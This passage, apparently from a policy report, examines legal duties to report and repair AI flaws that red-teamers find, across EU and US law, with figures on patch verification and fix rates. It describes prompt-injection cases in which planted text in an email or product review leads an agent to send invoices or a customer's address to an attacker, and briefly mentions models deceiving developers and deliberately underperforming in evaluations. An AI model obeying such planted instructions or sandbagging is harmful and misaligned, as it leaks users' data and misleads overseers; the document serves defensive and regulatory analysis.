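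The period starts when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the overview, the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, considers the Code's criteria for reporting incidents unclear, which leaves providers some leeway.

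Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that could hide the cause by altering the system. This notice requirement is sensible for AI because retraining a model could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

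Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if the organisation using a system (the deployer) can't reach the provider, or the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. But these rules will affect few companies soon. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page records that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

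### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most of the incidents that SB 53 defines involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer need not report a model for deceiving a red team that was testing for such deception. The exclusion removes a reason for developers to avoid these tests, but it also means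 the state may hear about the behaviour only once it has appeared outside a test.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits. An audit could catch flaws that incident reporting misses, if the auditor checks what a company did about its own red-team findings as well as whether it has a policy on them.

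| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act, and by when | Who is told | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident | Providers of models with systemic risk, in 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems, in 2 to 15 days | National authority | Set by each country |
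| AI Act, Article 20 | System breaks the Act's rules | Providers of high-risk systems, immediately | Distributors and deployers, and authorities if there is a risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Active exploitation or severe incident | Manufacturers, in 24 and 72 hours | Response team, ENISA and users | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repair | Any vulnerability | Manufacturers, "without delay" from 11 December 2027 | The public, after the fix | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
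| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, in 15 days or 24 hours | State emergency office or another authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | Large developers, in 72 hours from January 2027 | State | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each EU maximum is the higher of the two amounts, and turnover means worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so a large developer could be fined much more in the EU than in California. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and exempts the organisations that support open-source projects from all fines.

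### Flaws that have harmed no one yet

Under most of the reporting rules, a developer could take no action on a red-team finding until an attacker used it or someone got hurt. The clearest duty to act earlier is in the Cyber Resilience Act, which from 11 December 2027 requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks those vulnerabilities pose. The duty applies whether the finder is an attacker, an employee or a student.

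The Act also makes much of coordinated disclosure a legal requirement. A manufacturer whose products are in scope will need a disclosure policy that it enforces, a contact address for reports, and a contact point for users that isn't limited to automated tools. Once it has released a fix, it must publish a description of the vulnerability and its severity, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix if publishing sooner would be too dangerous. Under these rules, Cursor's delay in telling customers it had fixed the Mindgard flaw would be harder to defend.

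The law has some large gaps. The repair duty has no fixed number of days, so a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about what "without delay" means for a model that takes months to retrain. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards, though the reporting duties still apply. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may repair only the latest version, as long as users can move to it free of charge and without other costs. An AI company could therefore leave a flaw in an old model and offer everyone the new one, which may be reasonable if the new model lacks the flaw.

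More importantly, the Act concerns cybersecurity. A prompt injection that forwards invoices to strangers is clearly covered, because an outsider exploits it. An agent that deletes a user's photographs by mistake probably isn't, and neither is a chatbot that flatters its users. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions is a harder case, because it defeats a safeguard but may leave users' data protected. A developer could argue that the danger comes from the answer, not from a weakness in the product's security.

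For the most dangerous jailbreaks, Article 55 of the AI Act is probably more useful, and it already applies. It requires providers to mitigate *possible* systemic risks, so the duty applies before any incident occurs. Under the Code, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable or may soon become so, signatories must act, for example by restricting use, strengthening the safeguards or withdrawing the model.

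A red-team finding can also reach the regulator without any incident. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. They must update it if something materially undermines that explanation, including a near miss or evidence that an earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. A universal jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon would very likely require an update. The signatory has a "reasonable" time to update the report, then five business days to send it. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they keep some of the discretion that critics of the present system object to.

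A broader rule will apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Suppose red-teamers show that a recruitment tool rates women lower than equally qualified men. If that bias breached the Act, the provider would have to act even though no attacker was involved, and even if no employer had used the tool yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20* page, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product.

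California's SB 53 is more indirect. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines for failing to follow it. A developer whose framework promises to act on red-team findings could be fined up to $1 million for ignoring one. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less, as with the model cards in Cattell and colleagues' scheme.

In late 2026, a developer has an enforceable duty to deal with an unexploited flaw mainly if the flaw creates a systemic risk in the EU. The duty for ordinary prompt injections starts about a year later, and no start date has been set for many harmful but non-criminal answers from a general chatbot.

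### A red-team report as evidence in a lawsuit

Courts can also make a company pay for ignoring a flaw, but usually only after someone has been harmed. In a typical negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her loss. A red-team report dated before the harm makes it much harder for the company to argue, as companies often do, that it could not have foreseen the problem.

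However, the report must describe the flaw that caused the harm. In the Larkmail case, suppose a stranger had collected a customer's invoices through the mobile app on 26 April and used them to defraud her. The researcher's report of 2 March would prove that Larkmail knew about the prompt injection, but not that it knew the app still lacked the safeguard, which the researcher discovered only when she tested again. The customer would do better to argue that a careful company would have checked the app before restoring forwarding. The customer's case would be much stronger if the theft had happened after the researcher reported the missing safeguard.

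A report of a flaw doesn't establish that the developer could have repaired it. A developer could help its defence by showing that it tried several remedies for a known jailbreak and warned its customers about what remained. It could also blame the person who used the jailbreak for deliberately breaking the rules, but this argument is weaker if the developer's own red team had predicted such misuse.

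It is therefore rational, from a lawyer's point of view, to fear that companies will avoid writing down what they find, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention. US evidence law reduces this fear a little. Under the federal rules, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective, so a company need not leave a flaw unrepaired for fear that fixing it would be treated as an admission of fault. But the rule doesn't exclude a report that the company received before the injury. Once a company has such a report, its safest course is usually to repair the flaw, which is what supporters of liability want the law to encourage.

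### What changes on 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer certain kinds of damage because of a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without having to prove that the company was careless or knew about the flaw.

A red-team report could still decide a case by showing that the product was defective, which the claimant must prove. It could also defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, at least if the report dates from before the product left the manufacturer's control. This defence isn't available everywhere, because member states may limit it.

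The directive also makes such reports easier to obtain. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A manufacturer that leaves a vulnerability open in breach of the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore also make it easier for victims to win compensation. And a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect resulted from the lack of a security update that the manufacturer could have supplied.

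The directive is limited mostly by the kinds of damage it covers, which are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The owner of the deleted holiday photographs might have a claim, though the photographs would be hard to value. A Larkmail customer whose invoices a stranger read, but didn't damage, would have no claim under this directive, because loss of privacy alone doesn't count. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't count either. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may fill some of these gaps.

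### Whether reporting duties discourage testing

A company can report only what it knows, so a law that attaches duties to knowledge may reward ignorance. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting period starts when the manufacturer "becomes aware" of exploitation, and a company that never examines its records may never become aware. The problem will get worse from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to ensure, where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment, that they sell products without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. A company that red-teams its email assistant thoroughly and finds ten prompt injections may then have to delay the launch, while a competitor that barely tests its own assistant may know of none.

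EU legislators anticipated some of this. The exemption for good-faith testing means that finding a flaw doesn't by itself start the 24-hour period. The Cyber Resilience Act also provides that notifying doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, but it doesn't clearly stop a claimant from relying on the facts in a notification if she can get them another way. The most direct answer is to make testing compulsory too. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require "effective and regular" security tests. A company that avoided testing would then be breaking the law before anyone found a flaw.

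Lawmakers can also make it harder for companies to remain unaware of flaws. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, academic research and incident databases, and to tell users how to report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential that providers track relevant information continuously before an incident occurs, because it is easily lost. Companies can also learn of flaws from outside researchers, whom they don't control. The Code asks signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test in good faith, and to let them publish within 30 business days unless a higher systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

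These replies are fairly convincing for large AI developers, which have to red-team their models anyway and attract many outside testers. They are weaker for a small company that adds a model to its product. Such a company could meet a vague testing duty with a superficial test, and few researchers would check.

Reporting can also create a new danger. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, points out that manufacturers will often report exploited flaws before a patch exists. The EU's platform will therefore hold a constantly updated list of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in European products, which would be very valuable to an attacker who broke in. A response team may delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries on cybersecurity grounds, which reduces the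 risk a little. The risk would be far greater if manufacturers had to report every red-team finding, and this is a good reason to make the duty to report narrower than the duty to repair.

### Whether regulators could judge a fix

A duty to repair achieves little if the authority can't tell a real repair from a filter that blocks only the examples in the report. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after a serious incident with a high-risk system, and it may need most of that time just to reproduce the behaviour.

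The Commission's draft regulation of March 2026 would let it examine a general-purpose model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the systems that run it, with any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission could also make the provider stop keeping records that would show what the evaluators were testing. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomes these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He cites METR, a research organisation that evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its set-up couldn't reliably detect when the model was deliberately underperforming.

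Access is of little use without qualified evaluators, and Uuk accepts that there are very few. He proposes that until August 2028 the Commission should be able to appoint evaluators who come straight from AI companies, provided they have no current ties to any of them. They could not take a job with such a company for 12 months afterwards. This would bring in expertise quickly, but some of the first people to judge a developer's repairs might be its former employees. Because so few others are qualified, the compromise seems acceptable if the evaluators declare their interests publicly, as Uuk also recommends.

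Uuk identifies two further gaps that would weaken any order to repair a flaw. The AI Act and the draft both refer to periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but neither specifies when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. A single fine might cost a company less than withdrawing a popular model. The draft also does not provide for publishing evaluation results, so outsiders might never learn whether the Commission had found a flaw or accepted a poor repair. He wants the Commission to publish summaries with trade secrets removed.

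Regulators could also require developers to prove that their repairs work, rather than judge every repair themselves. The Code already requires each model report to include five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An authority could require a developer to rerun the finder's tests, along with new ones the developer hasn't seen before, and submit the results. A national regulator with a small technical staff could check those results much more easily than examine a model from scratch. It would still need to decide how many failures to allow, since a repaired model may still fail occasionally.

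## Whether a reported flaw in an AI model can be fixed

A regulator would have to allow some failures because a repaired model rarely stops failing altogether. A programmer can fix an ordinary program by rewriting the faulty line, which will then do the same thing every time it receives the same input. A language model's behaviour, however, comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody can point to the few that make it follow an instruction planted in an email. Most products also pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt may work one day and fail the next.

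### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, explains that a tester who gets one harmful answer doesn't yet know how often that prompt, or a similar one, would produce such an answer. She also can't say why the model gave it, so she can't predict which other prompts would work. She may not even be sure that the answer is harmful, because people disagree about harm and the company needs a detailed policy to settle the question.

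Ordinary security flaws are usually easier to reproduce, explain and grade. In one test, the team found that an AI video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool, and that this could let an attacker reach internal systems. Updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment fixed the flaw without any retraining.

A reported prompt is also only one of many that can trigger the same flaw. Suppose a pupil finds a sentence that makes an AI homework tutor write a whole essay. The developer can block that sentence, but the pupil can rephrase the request in more ways than anyone could list. The developer needs to fix the tutor's tendency to write essays when someone asks indirectly.

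Software patches can miss part of a problem too. *X.js* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found 94 advisories in which the demonstration of the flaw still worked on the version listed as patched. Some had harmless causes, such as a wrong version number in the advisory, but two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes first patches that left part of a vulnerability open or introduced a new one, and advises vendors to test for more than the original demonstration. Still, an engineer who has the code can state a rule, such as "no outside file may reach this function", and check every path that leads there, while a model's developer can state a rule but can only check samples of the model's behaviour.

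Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that mitigations reduce the risk from language models without eliminating it. They cite a theoretical result that for any answer a model has some chance of giving, a long enough prompt exists that will produce it. The result doesn't show that anyone could find that prompt in practice. Microsoft also sells AI products, so it gains if customers expect less of repairs. More usefully, the researchers advise developers to alternate attacks and repairs, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models, until an attack costs more than the attacker would gain.

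### The possible repairs

| Repair | What it removes | What it costs | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported prompt | That prompt and close copies | Very little | Developer or deployer |
| Retraining | Part of the tendency behind the prompt | Weeks of work, and perhaps refusals of harmless requests | Developer, or anyone who has the weights |
| Input and output filters | Requests and answers that the filter recognises | Extra computing, and some harmless requests blocked | Whoever runs the service |
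| Narrower permissions | The harmful action, even if the model still attempts it | Convenience | Usually the deployer |
| Withdrawal | All use through the company's own service | Revenue, and the product's benefits to users | Whoever runs the service |
| Documented warning | Nothing in the system, though some users may avoid the danger | Almost nothing | Developer or deployer |

Blocking the reported prompt is the quickest fix, but it is usually the weakest. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's tests instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely. But developers don't always block even public jailbreaks. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, found that many leading models were still vulnerable to one posted on Reddit more than seven months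 earlier. Several developers didn't reply to their report and others called it out of scope, so the delay may reflect a lack of interest more than technical difficulty.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on that a developer can attach to a model without retraining the whole model. Jailbreaks succeeded on all 100 sampled requests before the patch and on none afterwards. This result is encouraging for developers who hope to patch models on a schedule, but a patch can pass such a test by making the model refuse too much. For example, a model that no longer explains how to make a poison might also stop helping a student with chemistry. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 confirmed jailbreak failures from eight open models, which researchers can use to check whether a patch corrects a particular failure or suppresses a broad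 range of related answers.

A developer can also retrain its model continually. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how an imaginary developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. The developer trains the model against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak might get answers to only a few questions before it stops working. The developer claims only that each jailbreak will be of little use, not that it will ever find the last one. This approach works only if the developer notices the jailbreak, which is one reason to make reporting easy.

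A company can change a filter without changing the model, but Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can often get past filters that read only text, and recommend them as one layer of defense among several. The strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, so a developer that starts with weak safeguards is unlikely to match them within Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

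Narrower permissions are often the best repair for an agent, because they don't depend on the model behaving well. With Larkmail's confirmation step, Orrin's model could still follow a planted instruction, but it couldn't send the invoice unless the user agreed.

A safeguard has to be in the code, not just in the agent's instructions. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches to "skills", which are written instructions for how an agent should do a task. Before patching, 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill behaved unsafely, and afterwards only 3 did. In one of those three, the patched skill required the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's agreement, but the model ran the script immediately. In the other two, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section that the agent never reached during the task. Code that blocked the script until the user clicked a button would have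 prevented the first failure, whatever the model did.

A company can always withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or switch off the affected feature. This may be drastic for a minor flaw, such as occasional swearing, but it means a developer can't truthfully say it can do nothing about a dangerous one. As Fire and colleagues point out, however, a company can't withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

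A warning alone is a reasonable response when the flaw is minor and users can protect themselves. The panel that judged reports on OLMo took this approach when it amended the model card to exclude use for legal advice. A warning does little against a jailbreak, because the person using the jailbreak wants the forbidden answer.

### How many tests it takes to verify a repair

Suppose Larkmail's engineers send the repaired assistant 300 hostile test emails, and it doesn't forward a single invoice. The flaw may still be there. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would pass each test with a probability of 0.99, and all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 such emails would still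 collect about 100 invoices.

More generally, after *n* independent tests with no failures, the upper bound *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | About 4,500 |
| 20 | 14% | About 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
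| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But Larkmail's team confirmed the original flaw with twenty tests, and if it verified the repair with another twenty, it could not rule out a failure rate of one in eight emails. Likewise, the add-on that stopped jailbreaks on all 100 sampled requests could still fail on about 3% of similar ones. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injections in tools that automatically build and test software, ran each attack five times. Its slightly different formula puts the upper bound after five failed attempts at 43.4%, so it doesn't treat such a result as proof that an attack almost never works.

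The number of tests needed depends on how much harm a failure does and how often an attacker can try. 300 clean tests are plenty for an AI tutor that occasionally writes a student's essay, but even 30,000 may be too few for an assistant that reads millions of emails. A company can automate that many tests fairly cheaply, while an outside researcher with an ordinary account probably can't, so it makes sense to expect the company to run them and show the results to whoever reported the flaw.

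The arithmetic is also valid only if the tests resemble what an attacker will do. If all 300 emails contain the sentence from the original report, the result is a good estimate of how often that sentence works, but not of how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker whose email has failed will write a different one.

### Why the reported prompt is a poor test

The best evidence on this point comes from Google's open-weight Gemma models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each of four generations, then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three. Of the attacks developed against Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 itself, but only 2.4% worked on its successor, Gemma 4. When Mitra ran a new search against Gemma 4, 12.3% of the resulting attacks worked, about five times the rate for the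 old ones. Retesting only the old attacks could therefore have made the problem look nearly solved.

Attacks developed against the three later generations also mostly failed when replayed on Gemma 1, succeeding between 4.7% and 7.9% of the time. Google can't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks on models that didn't exist yet. An old prompt may therefore fail on a new model because it suited a different one, so its failure is weak evidence that the developer fixed the flaw.

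This is a small study by one researcher, who ran the search only three times for each model. A second, larger AI judge rated as harmful only 74% of the answers that the first had labelled harmful. Generations also differ from each other more than a model differs before and after a minor update, so old prompts might still test a small patch better than they test a new generation. Even so, the gap between replayed and fresh attacks appeared in every generation.

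A new version of a model can also be more vulnerable than the last. In Mitra's tests, Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2 in every run. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a similar result for Anthropic in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Of the attacks tried on all three models, 2.7% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% against the newer Fable 5.1.

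Part of that difference may come from the test, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a fix carries over to the next release. Rerunning old reports on every new version, as Cattell and colleagues propose, would catch some of the fixes that stop working, but the reruns also need to include new attacks.

After a finished product is patched against one attack, a variant may still work, as happened with ChatGPT. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), the security company Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025 about a prompt injection that could take data from a user's inbox, and OpenAI patched it in early August. In September, Radware reported a second attack that got around OpenAI's protections at the time. OpenAI patched that one in mid-December, according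 to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. A user who heard in August that the problem was fixed would therefore have been wrong to think her email was safe from similar attacks.

A fix can also cover one way of using a product and miss another. On 14 January 2026, X, Elon Musk's social network, said it had put measures in place after people used its Grok chatbot to digitally undress women in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that users were still producing such material in mid-January. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still made sexualised pictures of people even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented.

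*New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that in Reuters' tests Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. It says the new limits applied to public posts, but the private chatbot still produced the images. Failure rates this high can be detected with far fewer than 300 tests, and X could have found the gap in an afternoon by testing both public posts and the private chatbot. Particle.news also reports that OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, so it is hard to blame the limits of the technology.

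Testers of agent software have begun to look for such gaps. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a harmless test that replays the original demonstration of a flaw, then tries a second route to the same result. The test reproduced an officially recognised incomplete fix in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. The study is a pilot covering only four toolkits, but a company could add a test like this to every repair with little effort.

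### How often companies fix what testers find

The largest set of figures on repair comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a customer's systems. According to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, Cobalt's customers had resolved 38.4% of the serious findings from tests of AI applications in 2026, the lowest rate for any type of system Cobalt tracks. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations, puts the rate a year earlier at 21%. Testers rated 32% of AI findings as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

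Cobalt has an interest in making unresolved AI vulnerabilities look alarming, because it sells the kind of testing its report recommends. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) claims that two out of three serious AI vulnerabilities go unresolved, though its figure of 61.6% is closer to three out of five. The sample consists of Cobalt's customers, who may take security more seriously than companies that never pay for a test. The figure isn't directly comparable with Cyentia's, although the contrast makes it look worse still. Cyentia found that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, whereas Cobalt's figure describes a pool of findings.

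The 38.4% fix rate likely understates the share of AI flaws that can be fixed. Help Net Security gives three reasons for the low rate: few employees understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new, and the repair often depends on the company that supplied the model. Only the last has much to do with how models work, and even that is partly a problem of getting another company to act. The rate also nearly doubled in a year, which would be surprising if most of the open findings were impossible to repair. The median time to close a finding nearly doubled as well, perhaps because companies had begun to tackle harder cases.

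Companies' own accounts of their progress on repairs need checking. In the survey that accompanied Cobalt's data, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. The question covered all kinds of systems, so AI alone can't explain the gap.

Academic researchers who report flaws in AI agents have seen few repairs by the time they publish. *Takedown* (2025) lists 15 security issues in coding agents. Two were duplicates, and vendors had fixed two others and given them CVE numbers. Both fixed issues were in the ordinary code that checks an agent's commands, but so were several that remained open. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers reported prompt injections in email agents to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the researchers withheld them because the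 flaws were still open at publication and the numbers could have guided attackers to them. These email agents resemble Larkmail's assistant, and their makers could probably have reduced the danger by adding a confirmation step, even without a better model.

Microsoft's experience suggests one organisational reason for the delay. Its red team is responsible only for finding risks, while its product teams have the resources to mitigate them. This division is sensible because the people who built a product know best how to change it, but it also means that a finding can wait behind their other work. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many of their findings the product teams fixed.

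### Which flaws can carry a deadline

A repair deadline is fair only if the company can reasonably meet it and someone else can check whether it has. Flaws in a product's ordinary code, missing permission checks and leaks of one user's data to another all meet both conditions. The fastest organisations in Cyentia's data resolve half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Cyentia found that both groups start with about the same share of serious findings, so the slow organisations could not easily argue that their flaws are unusually difficult.

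A deadline can also be set for fixing prompt injections in agents, if it applies to the harmful action and not to the model's susceptibility. Larkmail can promise that by 31 May the assistant will not send anything to an unfamiliar address unless the user agrees, even though it can't promise that the model will never again follow a planted sentence. The researcher can check this on the website and in the mobile app. Some agents are useful because they act without asking, and their makers would dislike this rule. They could instead limit what the agent can reach, or accept that the product isn't ready to handle invoices.

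Jailbreaks, bias, flattery and invented facts are tendencies of the model itself. For most of these, a developer can accept only a duty to reduce the risk, because no one could verify that a tendency was gone. The duty should be specific, because a vague one would be easy to evade. It should require the developer to measure the failure rate before and after the repair, try new attacks as well as the reported one, check that harmless requests still work, and test each release again. It could also require the developer to give the finder a decision by a fixed date and to put a temporary fix in place for a serious flaw. Developers can't excuse every failure by saying that models are impossible to patch, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the newest models from two of the four leading developers and many in those from the other two.

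For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a regulator could reasonably be stricter and require the developer to bring the failure rate below an agreed level by a certain date, or else stop the model from answering questions on that subject. Some biologists would lose a useful tool for a while, but that would do less harm than leaving help with a biological weapon available to anyone who learns the jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model would have to meet the same standard before release.

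## Who must act when several companies share a flaw

A repair standard is of little use until everyone knows which company must meet it. The hypothetical Larkmail case involved two companies, one responsible for the assistant and one for the model. Many AI products depend on five or six parties, and each can give a plausible reason why another should act.

### The chain behind a customer-service agent

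Suppose a furniture shop called Brindle puts a customer-service agent on its website. A software company, Deskwise, built the agent and sells it to hundreds of shops. The agent runs on Orrin's language model. A fourth company, Linkport, makes the connector that passes requests between the agent and Brindle's order records. The connector follows a public protocol, a set of rules that lets any agent work with any connector. A foundation maintains the protocol.

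An attacker posts a sofa review that contains a hidden instruction. When a customer asks the agent whether the sofa is comfortable, the agent reads the review, looks up her last order and sends her home address to the attacker.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Whom it can easily tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin (model developer) | Text passing through its model, if its contracts allow it to look | How readily a later model follows planted instructions | Deskwise |
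| The foundation (protocol) | Only what others report | The rules, and the sample code that developers copy | Connector makers, through a public notice |
| Linkport (connector) | Its own code | Which records the connector releases | Deskwise and the foundation |
| Deskwise (application builder) | Everything the agent read and did | The agent's permissions in every shop | Orrin, Linkport and the shops |
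| Brindle (deployer) | Its chats, orders and complaints | Whether the agent is on, and what it can reach | Deskwise and its own customers |
| The customer | Her own chat | Whether she uses the agent | Brindle's support staff |

The customer probably sees an ordinary answer about a sofa. If she later suspects a leak and complains, Brindle's support staff will find a chat in which nothing looks wrong. Only Deskwise has the record of the agent reading the review and then sending the address, so Brindle has to pass on a complaint it can't confirm. A researcher who found the flaw might not be able to tell from Brindle's website who built the agent.

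Brindle can switch the agent off that afternoon. Deskwise can stop it from sending anything to outsiders, which would also protect hundreds of other shops. Linkport can restrict the connector to the logged-in customer's orders, and Orrin can train its next model to ignore such instructions more often. Because each repair would help, each company can argue that someone else's would be enough. Deskwise should take the lead, because it can see the whole failure and make a repair that others can check. However, Piao and colleagues found that application builders often don't mention AI in their disclosure policies, while model developers are more likely to say which AI reports they accept. A researcher may therefore send her report to Orrin simply because Orrin has a form for it.

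Some makers of connecting tools accept this kind of flaw as their own. *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how a prompt injection could expose login credentials through an AWS connector. AWS gave the flaw a CVE number and changed the connector rather than blaming the model for following the planted instruction. In *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), AWS likewise treated a setting that the language model could control as an authorisation fault in its own tool.

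### The Model Context Protocol

The protocol in the Brindle case has a real counterpart, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024 so that AI assistants could work with files, databases and other software, and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. A connector that follows the standard is called an MCP server.

In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Newsweek, 25 November), Matthews (2026) reported that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security identified publicly, but many of those it reported privately were still unfixed. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, did not blame any one company and said the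 flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP.

A finder who follows coordinated disclosure usually names a flaw only once a fix exists, so the public flaws would mostly be fixed ones even if publicity did nothing to get flaws fixed. The private count comes from Alt Security alone, and outsiders can't check how serious those flaws are or how long the developers have had to fix them.

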